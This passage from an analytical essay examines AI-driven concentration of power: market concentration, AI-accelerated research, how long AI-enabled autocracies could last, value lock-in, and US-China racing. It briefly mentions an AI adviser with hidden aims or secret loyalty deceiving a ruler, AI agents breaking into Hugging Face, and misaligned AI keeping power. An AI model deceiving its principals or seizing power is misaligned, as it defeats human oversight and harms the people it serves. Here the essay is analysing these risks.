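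The companies that supply the computing power are larger and fewer. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Three of them rent out computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic often have to rent it from companies they compete with. *Contested Ground* (2025), from the consultancy Charles River Associates, found that the industry is more concentrated in these upstream layers than downstream, where business customers typically use several AI suppliers.

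Market positions are also shifting somewhat upstream, in cloud computing and AI chips. *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox* (2026), an investor's blog post, reports that Google Cloud's revenue grew by 82% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 40% for Microsoft's Azure and 28% for Amazon's cloud business. In the same quarter, Google delivered its own AI chip systems to customers' data centres for the first time, making it a direct rival to Nvidia. But TSMC manufactures chips for both Google and Nvidia.

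Competition may not last even among the model developers. Narayanan and Kapur start from the Bertrand paradox, a standard result in economics. Two companies selling the same product will keep undercutting each other until the price falls to the cost of making one more unit. They think AI models come unusually close to this. They also estimate that at a 5% profit margin, investors would need $16–32 trillion of revenue a year to recover what they expect the industry to spend by the early 2030s. The upper figure is about a quarter of world GDP.

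Developers therefore have a strong reason to sell something that customers can't easily replace. They might, for example, sell an AI "digital worker" that sits in on every team and learns how the whole company runs. A firm that changed supplier would lose all that knowledge, so Narayanan and Kapur describe the digital worker as an employee that the firm effectively can't fire. If developers succeed, a few companies could become very hard to dislodge, and Narayanan and Kapur want governments to require portability before that happens. So Narayanan, one of the best-known advocates of treating AI as a normal technology, also thinks a normal technology could leave economic power in few hands.

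Three evenly matched companies might be enough to keep prices down, but it is less clear whether they would protect a democracy, since all three could lobby for the same law.

### What a lead is worth

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, matter more to this debate than a fourth or fifth company would, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the frontier by about three months on average. Kapoor and Narayanan say the public is "at most a few months" behind, but give no measurement. The gap in scores was still substantial in September 2026, when Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points on the Artificial Analysis index for its newest open model, against 58 for Anthropic's best.

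Such estimates compare models that people can use, so they leave out any that a developer keeps to itself, as Anthropic did for a time with Mythos. Secrecy might also lengthen the lag. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of training on their models' answers, which nobody can do with a model its owner doesn't sell.

How much a lag in months matters depends on how much the leader gets done in a month. Suppose rivals match each of the leader's models four months after it appears. At today's pace, the leader is four months of progress ahead. If AI makes the leader's research five times faster and rivals still take four months to match each model, the lead equals 20 months of progress at today's pace (4 × 5). If the rivals don't speed up, the gap keeps growing.

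| Speed of the leader's research | Gap if rivals stay four calendar months behind | Gap after one year if rivals keep today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 4 months of progress | 4 months of progress |
| Twice as fast | 8 | 16 |
| Five times as fast | 20 | 52 |
| Ten times as fast | 40 | 112 |

Epoch's Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 20 months of progress is worth about 23 points. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 17 points higher than GPT-5, from August 2025. A company in the third row would be further ahead of its rivals than Astra is ahead of GPT-5, even though the rivals would be only four calendar months behind.

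The middle column is the better guess if ideas and staff keep moving between companies, while the last column fits a secret project better. The whole table depends on the speed-up lasting, and it might not if researchers ran short of chips for experiments.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI developers say their models now do part of the work of AI research and development. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people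 still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

The speed-up these numbers imply is much smaller than it seems. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were perhaps a third of a software engineer's work before AI, and that the rest was deciding what to build and making sure it worked for customers. If the same were true at Anthropic, and Claude did 80% of the coding instantly, a project would still take about 73% as long as before, so the work would go about 1.4 times as fast. Even if all the coding were instant, it would go only 1.5 times as fast. For engineers to work five times as fast, AI would have to remove four-fifths of the whole job, including most of the work that isn't coding.

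Independent researchers have tested how well AI makes the decisions in research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave AI agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public. They did all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

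This is good evidence that the agents they tested could not replace researchers, but the study covered only two papers, and authors may mark down an answer that differs from their own. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months later. Narayanan's team, which worked on the study, argues in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that the tests with more optimistic results cover only narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check.

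If AI had made research at the leading companies several times faster, the best models should be improving faster too. On Epoch's index, the rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year, close to the earlier trend. AI may be making up for ideas that are getting harder to find, which would hide some of its effect, but a fivefold speed-up would be difficult to miss for long.

Narayanan says his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI, which in turn builds still better AI) breaks the pattern. In a footnote to the *Guide*, he and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if developers achieve it. Even then, he doubts superintelligence would follow. He expects self-improvement to help mainly with tasks whose results a computer can check, and thinks outside limits would remain, such as clinical trials that take 10 to 15 years.

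This argument gives good reason to doubt that a cure for cancer will come suddenly. It is less reassuring about power, because it is easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer system has succeeded. A developer whose AI improved rapidly only at hacking would still have gained an ability that a small group would want to keep for itself.

### Findings that would count against the view

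One of its predictions already looks doubtful. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't clearly against anyone's interests, so this finding may not contradict the prediction as worded. But it does count against Page's hope that AI will make citizens harder to manipulate.

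On research, the most informative result would be a larger version of the test by Kirgis and colleagues in which authors accepted the agents' answers to most of their questions. A rise of 30 points or more a year on Epoch's index, sustained over several new models, would point the same way. If open-weight models fell a year or more behind during that rise, the public would be losing access to anything close to the best AI.

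The case for competition would be weaker if one developer held the lead for a couple of years and raised its prices without losing customers. Some warning signs would appear earlier and be easier to check, such as contracts that keep a customer from taking its records and its agents' accumulated knowledge to another supplier. Page's argument would be in doubt if popular assistants favoured their owners' interests on questions such as how to regulate AI. Outsiders can test this today by asking several companies' models the same questions and comparing the answers.

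## Does concentrated power last?

Writers disagree about how long a small group could rule if it used AI to gain power that nobody else could check. Some expect its rule to collapse, because a ruler whom nobody dares to correct makes bigger and bigger mistakes. Others expect it to last, because AI could remove the things that brought down earlier dictatorships. The disagreement affects what people should do now. A regime that eventually collapsed might kill a great many people first, but the survivors would get another chance. People would have to prevent a permanent one, because they couldn't undo it.

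China's famine of 1959 to 1961 shows that a regime can make terrible mistakes and stay in power. The argument that dictatorships are brittle therefore needs evidence both that dictators govern badly and that governing badly eventually drives them from power.

### Why unchecked rulers go wrong

The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the best-known case that concentrated power is brittle in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks. He thinks every institution makes mistakes, and that what matters is whether it has self-correcting mechanisms, or ways to find and admit its errors. Scientific journals publish papers that refute earlier ones, and a researcher can make her career by proving a famous colleague wrong. In a democracy, voters can reverse a choice they regret at the next election, and courts and newspapers can expose errors in the meantime. A dictator has reason to weaken all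 of these, because each lets somebody tell him he is wrong.

Officials in a dictatorship also learn to hide bad news. In his chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gives the example of Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade the Soviet Union. Pointing out a coming disaster was close to dissent, which was close to disloyalty. But Caplan adds that such regimes can be very effective once the leader takes a problem seriously. Stalin got nuclear weapons very quickly by making them the top priority of the Soviet economy.

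Autocracies also appear to inflate their official statistics. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez compared countries' reported growth with satellite measurements of their lights at night. He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35%, so a true rate of 3% might be reported as 4%. This doesn't prove that rulers believe the published figures, since they may privately have more accurate ones.

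AI might give a ruler better information. An AI agent has no career to protect, and it could estimate a harvest from satellite photographs instead of relying on a report from the local party secretary. Harari thinks this could erode one of democracy's advantages. Central planners in the twentieth century received far more information than they could process, whereas AI tends to work better when all the data is in one place.

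People who fear punishment write less of what they believe, though, so a model that learns from their posts learns little about dissent. The political scientist Eddie Yang describes this as a "digital dictator's dilemma" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Using data on Chinese censorship, Yang found that AI was less accurate at picking out posts to censor when there had been more repression beforehand. Its accuracy fell further in crises, when people began to speak more openly and the government most needed to know what they thought.

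Harari also warns dictators that they might become captives of their own systems. The Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control the information that reached him, which made Sejanus the most powerful man in Rome for a time. An AI adviser with its own aims or a secret loyalty to the company that built it would have to deceive only one isolated ruler in a dictatorship, but in a democracy it would also have to deceive judges, legislators and journalists.

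### The J-curve

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in *The J Curve* (2006) that a graph of countries' stability against their openness is shaped like a J. Closed countries such as North Korea are moderately stable. Stability drops steeply as a country starts to open, then climbs to its highest level in mature democracies. Countries in the dip are the most likely to break down under stress, because their people can see what is wrong and organise against it before the country has courts and elections that can settle the conflict.

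On this account, concentrated power becomes fragile mainly when a ruler relaxes control. Mikhail Gorbachev allowed more criticism and some competitive elections in the late 1980s, and the Soviet state broke apart within a few years. A cautious dictator could conclude from this that he should never allow such reforms.

Bremmer has since come to doubt that democracies will keep their advantage. In a 2025 article, published in the Oman Observer as *Can democracy survive AI?*, he wrote that he had drawn his curve when the internet was helping citizens organise. Since then, governments and large technology companies have gathered enormous amounts of data and learned to use it to influence what people see and believe. He expects AI to flatten the J into a shallow U at first, making tightly closed and extremely open societies more fragile. If a few actors then gain control of the best models, closed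 countries could become the more stable ones, and he thinks the United States could drift towards rule by a small group of technology magnates.

Bremmer believes that only a victory for decentralised, open-source AI would prevent this. He offers no measurements to support the new curve, and his claim that closed models have the momentum is debatable, since the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by only a few months.

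### How dictators fall

Data on past dictatorships give a starting point for estimating how long an AI-enabled one might last. Svolik (2012) distinguishes a dictator's problem of controlling the masses from that of sharing power with the elite, and the elite has usually been the greater threat. Roughly two-thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost power by unconstitutional means. Insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of that group, or close to half of all dictators. Those who did not lose power unconstitutionally include dictators who died in office or left it as the rules required.

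A ruler's fall doesn't necessarily end the regime. The generals who remove him may install one of their own and change almost nothing else. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) found that researchers who treat a change of leader as the end of a regime underestimate the stability of autocratic regimes by about 50%. Counting only transitions to democracy makes these regimes seem to survive twice as long as they do, because one autocracy often replaces another. AI that protected a dictator from his colleagues would therefore do more to prolong his personal rule than to prolong autocracy, which often survives such coups anyway.

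Small differences in a regime's yearly risk of ending lead to very large differences in its chance of surviving over time. If a regime has the same chance h of ending every year, its chance of lasting t years is (1 − h)^t.

| Chance of ending each year | Chance of lasting 50 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 61% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 37% | 0.7% |
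| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regime has a 5% risk of collapse each year, made up of 2 percentage points for plots by insiders, 1.5 for fights over succession, 1 for popular revolt and 0.5 for defeat in war. If AI removed every risk except war, the total would fall to 0.5% a year. The regime would have a 78% chance of lasting 50 years, long enough to outlive most of the adults it ruled, but less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. So fairly ordinary AI could make a tyranny last a lifetime, but a permanent tyranny would have to eliminate even the rarest causes of collapse.

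The formula unrealistically assumes a constant risk. A new regime may become safer as it settles in and weaker as its leader ages. Observers also don't know any regime's risk beforehand. If nine in ten new dictatorships have a 5% yearly risk of ending and the rest have a 0.1% risk, about 16% will last fifty years, and 58% of those survivors will be from the low-risk group. North Korea's government has lasted since 1948, so it is more worrying than its early record alone would have suggested.

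### Caplan's case for a permanent tyranny

Totalitarian governments try to control nearly every part of life and to remake their subjects in line with an ideology. The most notorious ones were fairly short-lived, which Caplan leans towards seeing as a lucky accident rather than inevitable. The Nazis lost power only through military defeat, and Hitler's generals had wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, secure even while millions starved.

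The next generation of leaders changed the Soviet Union and China. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy after Mao's. Caplan thinks the Soviet Union could have survived the 1980s if its leaders had considered only hardliners for the post they gave Gorbachev in 1985. In his view, totalitarianism ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it, even though they could have done so.

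Bryan Caplan thinks the successors of totalitarian rulers softened mostly because they could see that freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials travelled abroad and lost faith in their own system. A regime can prevent this by cutting itself off, but then it can't borrow other countries' ideas, falls behind, and may end up too weak to defend itself. A totalitarian government that ruled the whole world wouldn't face this problem, because it could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it.

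Caplan put the chance that such a government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5%. His estimate dropped to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never fell and rose to 25% if only one country remained. Cheap genetic screening under extensive government regulation raised the estimate only to 10%. He acknowledges that these are guesses, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc is little more than one observation. One commenter in *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, an online discussion among effective altruists, expected conventional political scientists and most historians to find the idea far-fetched.

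Caplan barely discusses AI in the chapter. The technologies that worried him were brain scans that could expose secret sceptics in the party, psychiatric drugs that could make people more docile, genetic engineering of obedient citizens, and life extension that could keep a dictator healthy indefinitely. He doubted that better surveillance alone would make totalitarian rule last longer, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year had been enough to keep a country afraid. He also thought it highly implausible that the first country to make a breakthrough in a field such as AI could keep its monopoly long enough to dominate the world.

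His argument counts against some of the safety plans that would concentrate power. He warns that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could lead people to create a world government, which might then turn totalitarian and leave no outside world to escape to. But he accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed. His dispute with Bostrom is therefore partly about how dangerous the other technologies are.

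### How AI could keep an order unchanged

Totalitarian states have typically fallen because of war, resistance or failed succession, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could allow an institution to overcome all three. They claim it would be technically possible for such an institution to pursue almost any set of values, good or terrible, for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

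The founders would first record what they want in great detail. A written constitution is too vague, as two centuries of argument about the American one show. The founders could instead store an entire AI system with the right values or, if the technology ever existed, a digital copy of a founder's brain. When a new question came up, the institution would run the stored mind and ask it.

The institution would then keep the record from changing. People forget and reinterpret what their founders meant, but a computer can copy a file exactly and check it for errors. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and the institution compares all the copies annually and replaces any that differ from the majority. With three copies, the values are at risk only if at least two fail in the same year, which has a probability of about 0.03%. With five copies,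 the probability is about one in 100,000, and with nine it is about one in 80 million.

AI systems with the founders' values would also do the institution's work. Human organisations gradually change as officials grow old and train successors, but the institution could restart an AI official from its original state whenever its behaviour began to drift. AI would also serve as police and soldiers, so rulers would have no human guards who might desert them. An institution with overwhelming economic and military power could prevent rivals from arising and could spread its facilities widely enough to survive natural disasters.

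The arithmetic about copies holds only if they fail independently. If they all share a flaw that has a 0.1% chance each year of making them fail together, adding copies doesn't help, and the institution has an even chance of failing within about 700 years. Shared flaws are likely among systems that one team trained with one method. An institution could reduce this risk by using systems with different designs, but those systems might interpret the founders' wishes differently.

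The plan also requires people to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, which suggests that AI companies haven't solved it. But if alignment fails, ordinary people might not get their power back, because the AI systems might keep it.

A deeper difficulty is that an order that never changes can't learn. Suppose the founders' rules for growing food turn out, after three centuries, to ruin the soil. If the AI officials can't revise the rules, they will keep ruining it. If they can, they need a way to decide which revisions the founders would have accepted, and a long series of reasonable revisions could take the rules far from the originals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would answer that the officials can learn facts while keeping their goals fixed. That works well for farming, where the goal is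 clear. It is harder when a discovery makes the goal itself look confused, as when a racist regime learns that the race it favors has no biological basis.

Mistakes of this kind do less harm to a government without rivals. A world government that ruined some of its soil might only be poorer for a century, whereas one of several rival blocs might lose a war. Whether lock-in is possible therefore depends heavily on whether one group can first dominate the world or agree with its rivals to stop competing. Caplan's estimates depend mostly on the same thing, although he was thinking about different technologies.

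The founders also have to want a permanent order. A dictator who gave authority to a system that nobody could amend could not later change his mind, and few dictators would want that. He might have the system take over only when he died, but his colleagues would then have a strong reason to sabotage it while he was still alive.

### What surveillance has done so far

The best evidence that AI helps rulers stay in power is *AI-tocracy*, the 2023 study of China that Carvalho cites. Beraja and colleagues compared local governments' contracts for facial-recognition systems with news reports of unrest. They found that local governments bought the technology after unrest and had less unrest afterward. Places with more protests might buy cameras for unrelated reasons, so they also used the weather, which affects whether people gather in the street but doesn't depend on politics. Weather that usually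 brings people out to protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology.

The contracts also helped the winning companies develop more software, including products for commercial customers. This counts against Caplan's argument that closed regimes eventually fall behind, because in this industry at least, government spending on control paid for innovation. A companion study by the same economists, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of domestic unrest.

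Neither study measures whether regimes last longer. A fall in protests over a few months could prolong a government's rule, or it could hide discontent that erupts later. The studies also cover tools that are now old. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay published by Georgetown Security Studies Review in 2026 or shortly before, predicts much larger effects from newer tools, including drones that would be loyal to the government when human police might not be. The essay offers no new data, but its argument is consistent with Acemoglu's model of revolt, in which automated policing protects an elite by making revolt too destructive.

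In November 2022, after a fire in the city of Urumqi killed at least ten people, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against the government's strict COVID-19 controls, some holding up blank sheets of paper. Police used phone data to trace people who had been there, so surveillance helped them punish protesters, but it hadn't stopped thousands of strangers from acting together. Within about two weeks the government dropped most of the controls. The protests were probably only one reason, since the virus was already spreading too fast to contain and the economy was suffering. The regime corrected a harmful policy without losing any of its power, which neither side of the debate would have predicted with much confidence.

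Succession is still a weak point for China's government, and AI surveillance won't settle who should lead next. The publisher's description of Svolik's 2012 book gives contemporary China as an example of a dictatorship with regular and institutionalised changes of leader. But China removed the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022. The party had solved the problem of succession for a while and gave up its solution within a few years.

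### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson's *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) suggests that lasting liberty depends on the power of society as well as the power of the state. The book places each country on a graph with these two powers as its axes. When the state is much stronger than society, it becomes what the book calls a Despotic Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. When the state is too weak to settle disputes, people live under an Absent Leviathan, dominated by warlords or stifling custom. In the book's account, liberty lasts only in the corridor between the two, where a capable state faces a society strong enough to restrain it.

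A country has to keep changing to stay in the corridor. If the state gains a new ability, such as taxing every transaction electronically, then courts, journalists and voters' organisations have to become better at checking it. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who runs to stay in the same place. The corridor widens as state and society both grow stronger, so liberty becomes easier to keep.

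The book doesn't plot countries' histories, because scoring centuries of events takes so much judgement. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) used four AI models to score twelve countries on both axes for each decade up to 2020. On the resulting map, Britain stays inside the corridor throughout, while China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 move above it and remain there. Chile leaves with the coup of 1973 and returns towards it after the transition of 1990, which suggests that leaving the corridor isn't always permanent. China and Iran show that a revolution against an unpopular ruler can leave the state stronger than before.

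Songhori's scores are a rough guide. The models had probably learned from the same expert ratings that he used to check them, and the decade-to-decade changes in their scores for state power hardly matched those ratings. Part of the mismatch arises because the expert measure records only whether a state controls its territory, and it barely changes in most established states.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government with AI could watch and control its citizens more closely and become despotic. If companies and private groups had better AI than the government, people might stop relying on the state or obeying it, and the state could become absent. They expect some of the change to come through everyday administration, as AI takes over decisions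 that officials used to make at their own discretion.

Suppose a tax office automates its audits in a year, while the tribunals that hear appeals still take two years to decide a case. The state has become more powerful and society hasn't, even though nobody has taken away any rights. Faster tribunals could restore the balance, as could free AI advice that helped taxpayers appeal, provided the tribunals could handle the extra cases. The framework doesn't specify how fast either side has to move, so it is more useful for spotting a dangerous trend than for predicting when a country will leave the corridor.

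It also covers the loss of liberty more fully than its recovery. A country usually returns to the corridor because some organisations outside the state have survived. The Georgetown essay, drawing on the political scientist Eva Bellin, attributes Tunisia's successful transition after 2011 partly to its independent trade union federation, and Egypt's failure to the weakness of such groups. In 2021 Tunisia's president suspended parliament and began to rule by decree, so a strong union wasn't enough to protect the new democracy for long. A regime that used AI to replace workers would weaken unions without having to ban them.

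### Evidence that would favour each side

The most useful test would be the death of a long-serving autocrat whose security services relied heavily on AI. If the successor relaxed the regime's controls, as Khrushchev and Deng did, Caplan's view that leaders matter more than surveillance would be more plausible. If officials kept following the old leader's instructions through systems he had left behind, and the successor couldn't change them, that outcome would be the first real case of the lock-in that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe.

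Coups would provide evidence sooner, because there are more of them. If insider plots became less common in countries that had automated their guards and surveillance, with no similar fall elsewhere, that would support the case for permanence. A coup by whoever administered the automated guards would suggest that AI had only changed which insiders a ruler should fear. Researchers would need to count failed coups as well as successful ones, and to record separately whether the regime survived, as Geddes and colleagues recommend with their data.

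If AI gives autocrats more accurate information and they act on it, countries that automate their administration should make fewer of the large errors that officials once hid, such as crop failures that the capital learns about too late. Brittleness would look more likely if such errors continued, or if several ministries using the same model made the same mistake at once. Martínez's comparison of reported growth with night-time lights could also test the argument about bad information, but less reliably, because a government might correct its private figures and go on publishing false ones.

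The number of independent powers is probably the best indicator of whether a world order will be permanent. As long as several states can build advanced AI and their citizens can see how people live elsewhere, Caplan's dilemma still applies to all of them. The dilemma would weaken if one state gained a lead that others couldn't close, or if all the leading powers governed in much the same way, because their elites would then have nothing better to compare themselves with.

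## How nationalism affects the ability to govern AI

The world still has many independent powers partly because people are loyal to their own nations and resist foreign rule. Nationalism is the belief that members of a nation owe one another a special loyalty and that the nation should govern itself. Many nationalists also want their nation to be stronger than its rivals, but a person can be a nationalist without wanting this. In his 1945 essay *Notes on Nationalism*, George Orwell reserved "nationalism" for the desire for national power and prestige, and used "patriotism" for devotion to a place and its way of life. People who think nationalism helps in governing AI are mostly thinking of loyalty to the nation, while people who fear it are mostly thinking of the desire to be ahead of rivals.

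### Trust among strangers

In a democracy, people who lose elections are expected to obey laws they voted against, and taxpayers are expected to fund hospital care for people they will never meet. In *On Nationality* (1995), the political philosopher David Miller argues that people accept these obligations more readily when they see the others as members of their own community and trust them to do the same. The political theorist Yael Tamir argues in *Liberal Nationalism* (1993) that liberals depend on national loyalty without admitting it. For example, a welfare state gives a poor citizen far more than it gives a much poorer foreigner, and most liberals accept this.

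A country where AI did most of the work would need a lot of this trust. Its government would have to tax a few very profitable firms and share the money among millions of people who no longer had jobs and so could not strike. If Miller is right, voters would be more likely to keep supporting this redistribution if they saw the recipients as members of their own nation.

The economist Edward Miguel found some evidence for the claim in *Tribe or Nation?* (2004), which compared a rural district in Kenya with one in Tanzania. Kenyan politicians had long competed for the support of ethnic groups, while Tanzania's first president, Julius Nyerere, promoted Swahili and had schools teach a common national history. In the Kenyan district, ethnically mixed areas raised less money for primary schools than uniform areas did. In the Tanzanian district, mixed areas did about as well as uniform ones. The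 study covered only two districts, and Kenya and Tanzania differed in other ways too, so it can't settle the matter. But it suggests that governments can build national trust and that this trust helps people fund shared services such as schools.

But national loyalty usually doesn't extend to people in other countries. Kenyans could be very generous to one another and still have little to share if American companies earned most of the profits from AI.

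### A world of many states

Nationalism also makes it harder for one government to rule everybody. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because nationalist movements broke up the European empires. France had more than 400,000 soldiers in Algeria in the late 1950s and still had to leave in 1962. If Caplan is right that a lasting world tyranny is much less likely while many countries remain independent, nationalist resistance to foreign rule protects everyone.

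AI could weaken the protection that national loyalty gives against foreign rule. Foreign rule has been expensive because an occupier needs soldiers willing to serve far from home and local people willing to run the schools, police and tax offices. An occupier with robot patrols and AI administrators would need fewer of both. National loyalty would then matter mainly before a war, when it gives people a reason to pay for their country's defence and support joining alliances.

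### Why rivalry makes restraint expensive

Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One automates freely and grows by 4% a year. The other keeps caseworkers, teachers and drivers in jobs that AI could do better, and grows by 2%. After 20 years the first economy is about 47% larger, and if both countries spend the same share of income on defence, its military budget is too. The second country might be a better place to live, but its government would struggle to justify the policy if the first country was hostile.

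Nationalism can also protect jobs. In December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, supported American dockworkers who opposed automated ports, and wrote that the savings from automation were nowhere near the harm to American workers. Many of the shipping companies were foreign, which made it easier to side with the workers. But nationalists will probably defend human work mainly where rivals gain little military advantage from replacing it, because a rival's automated port doesn't threaten a country the way an automated army would.

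Fear of a foreign enemy also makes people more willing to trust their leaders with extra power. In Gallup's polls, George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% to 90% within two weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, less than seven weeks after the attacks. A president who announced that a rival was months away from superintelligence might get similar support, and secrecy would keep most people from checking the claim.

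Rival governments would find it hard to compare their strength in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI cannot be counted the way planes or missiles can, so two states might go to war with each expecting to win. The paper also says that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, the United States, which says it is already in a race, could be the one to start it.

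### When a wish to be ahead rules out restraint

Suppose two states each decide whether to race to build the most powerful AI or to hold back until engineers know how to control it. The invented numbers in the table show what each outcome is worth to one state. The other state faces the same choice.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 4 | 0 |
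| This state races | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both hold back, but a state that holds back alone does worst. A state should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because both sides want the same outcome and need only convince each other that they will hold back.

Now suppose each state also cares about being ahead. Add to its payoff a weight w multiplied by the difference between its own payoff and the other state's. (The political scientist Joseph Grieco used a formula of this kind in 1988 to explain why states turn down agreements that would benefit both.) If the other state holds back, racing is worth 3 + 3w and holding back is still worth 4, so racing is better when

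3 + 3w > 4, which simplifies to **w > 1/3**.

Racing was already the better reply to a state that races, so above one third it is better whatever the other state does. Both states then race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4. The assurance problem has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state would race even if it completely trusted the other not to.

A smaller weight also makes restraint harder to sustain. A state will now hold back only if it thinks the chance of the other doing the same exceeds 2/3 + w, so a state with a weight of 0.2 needs to be 87% sure. One state with a weight above a third is enough to start a race, because the other will see that it would fall behind if it alone held back.

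A large w can have causes other than nationalism. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states worry about a rival's gains when the rival could use them to attack. Two governments without national pride might still race if they believed the winner could conquer the loser. Claims that superintelligence would give its owner complete dominance therefore encourage a race even among non-nationalists.

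Inspections could prevent cheating where goodwill wouldn't. If inspectors caught a cheating state immediately and the other state restarted its own programme, both would end up in a race worth 2 to each. However much a state valued being ahead, that would be worse than the 4 it would get by complying. Inspections that work this quickly would be hard to build.

### What the United States and China have done

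The US and Chinese governments began talking about AI in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and that the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

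Trump was much less cooperative in public. That same week he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). But he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

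In a speech before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. He added that competition between the two countries wouldn't affect this (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

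Trump and Xi's agreement on military AI is vague. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole, and says that China's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on weapons. It also notes that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

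Rivalry between the US and China continued. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to five more countries, to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres there. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said that Beijing saw an internal fight in the American government and didn't know whom to talk to.

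A channel for reporting AI incidents between countries may be worth more than statements of principle. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government announced it only two days later, after monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments on both sides of the Cold War had agreed on a convention that obliges countries to give early warning of nuclear accidents that could affect others. Signing it required little trust. But other countries can detect radiation even if the country responsible stays silent, whereas an AI company's accident might leave no trace abroad.

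### Does talk of a race turn people against rules?

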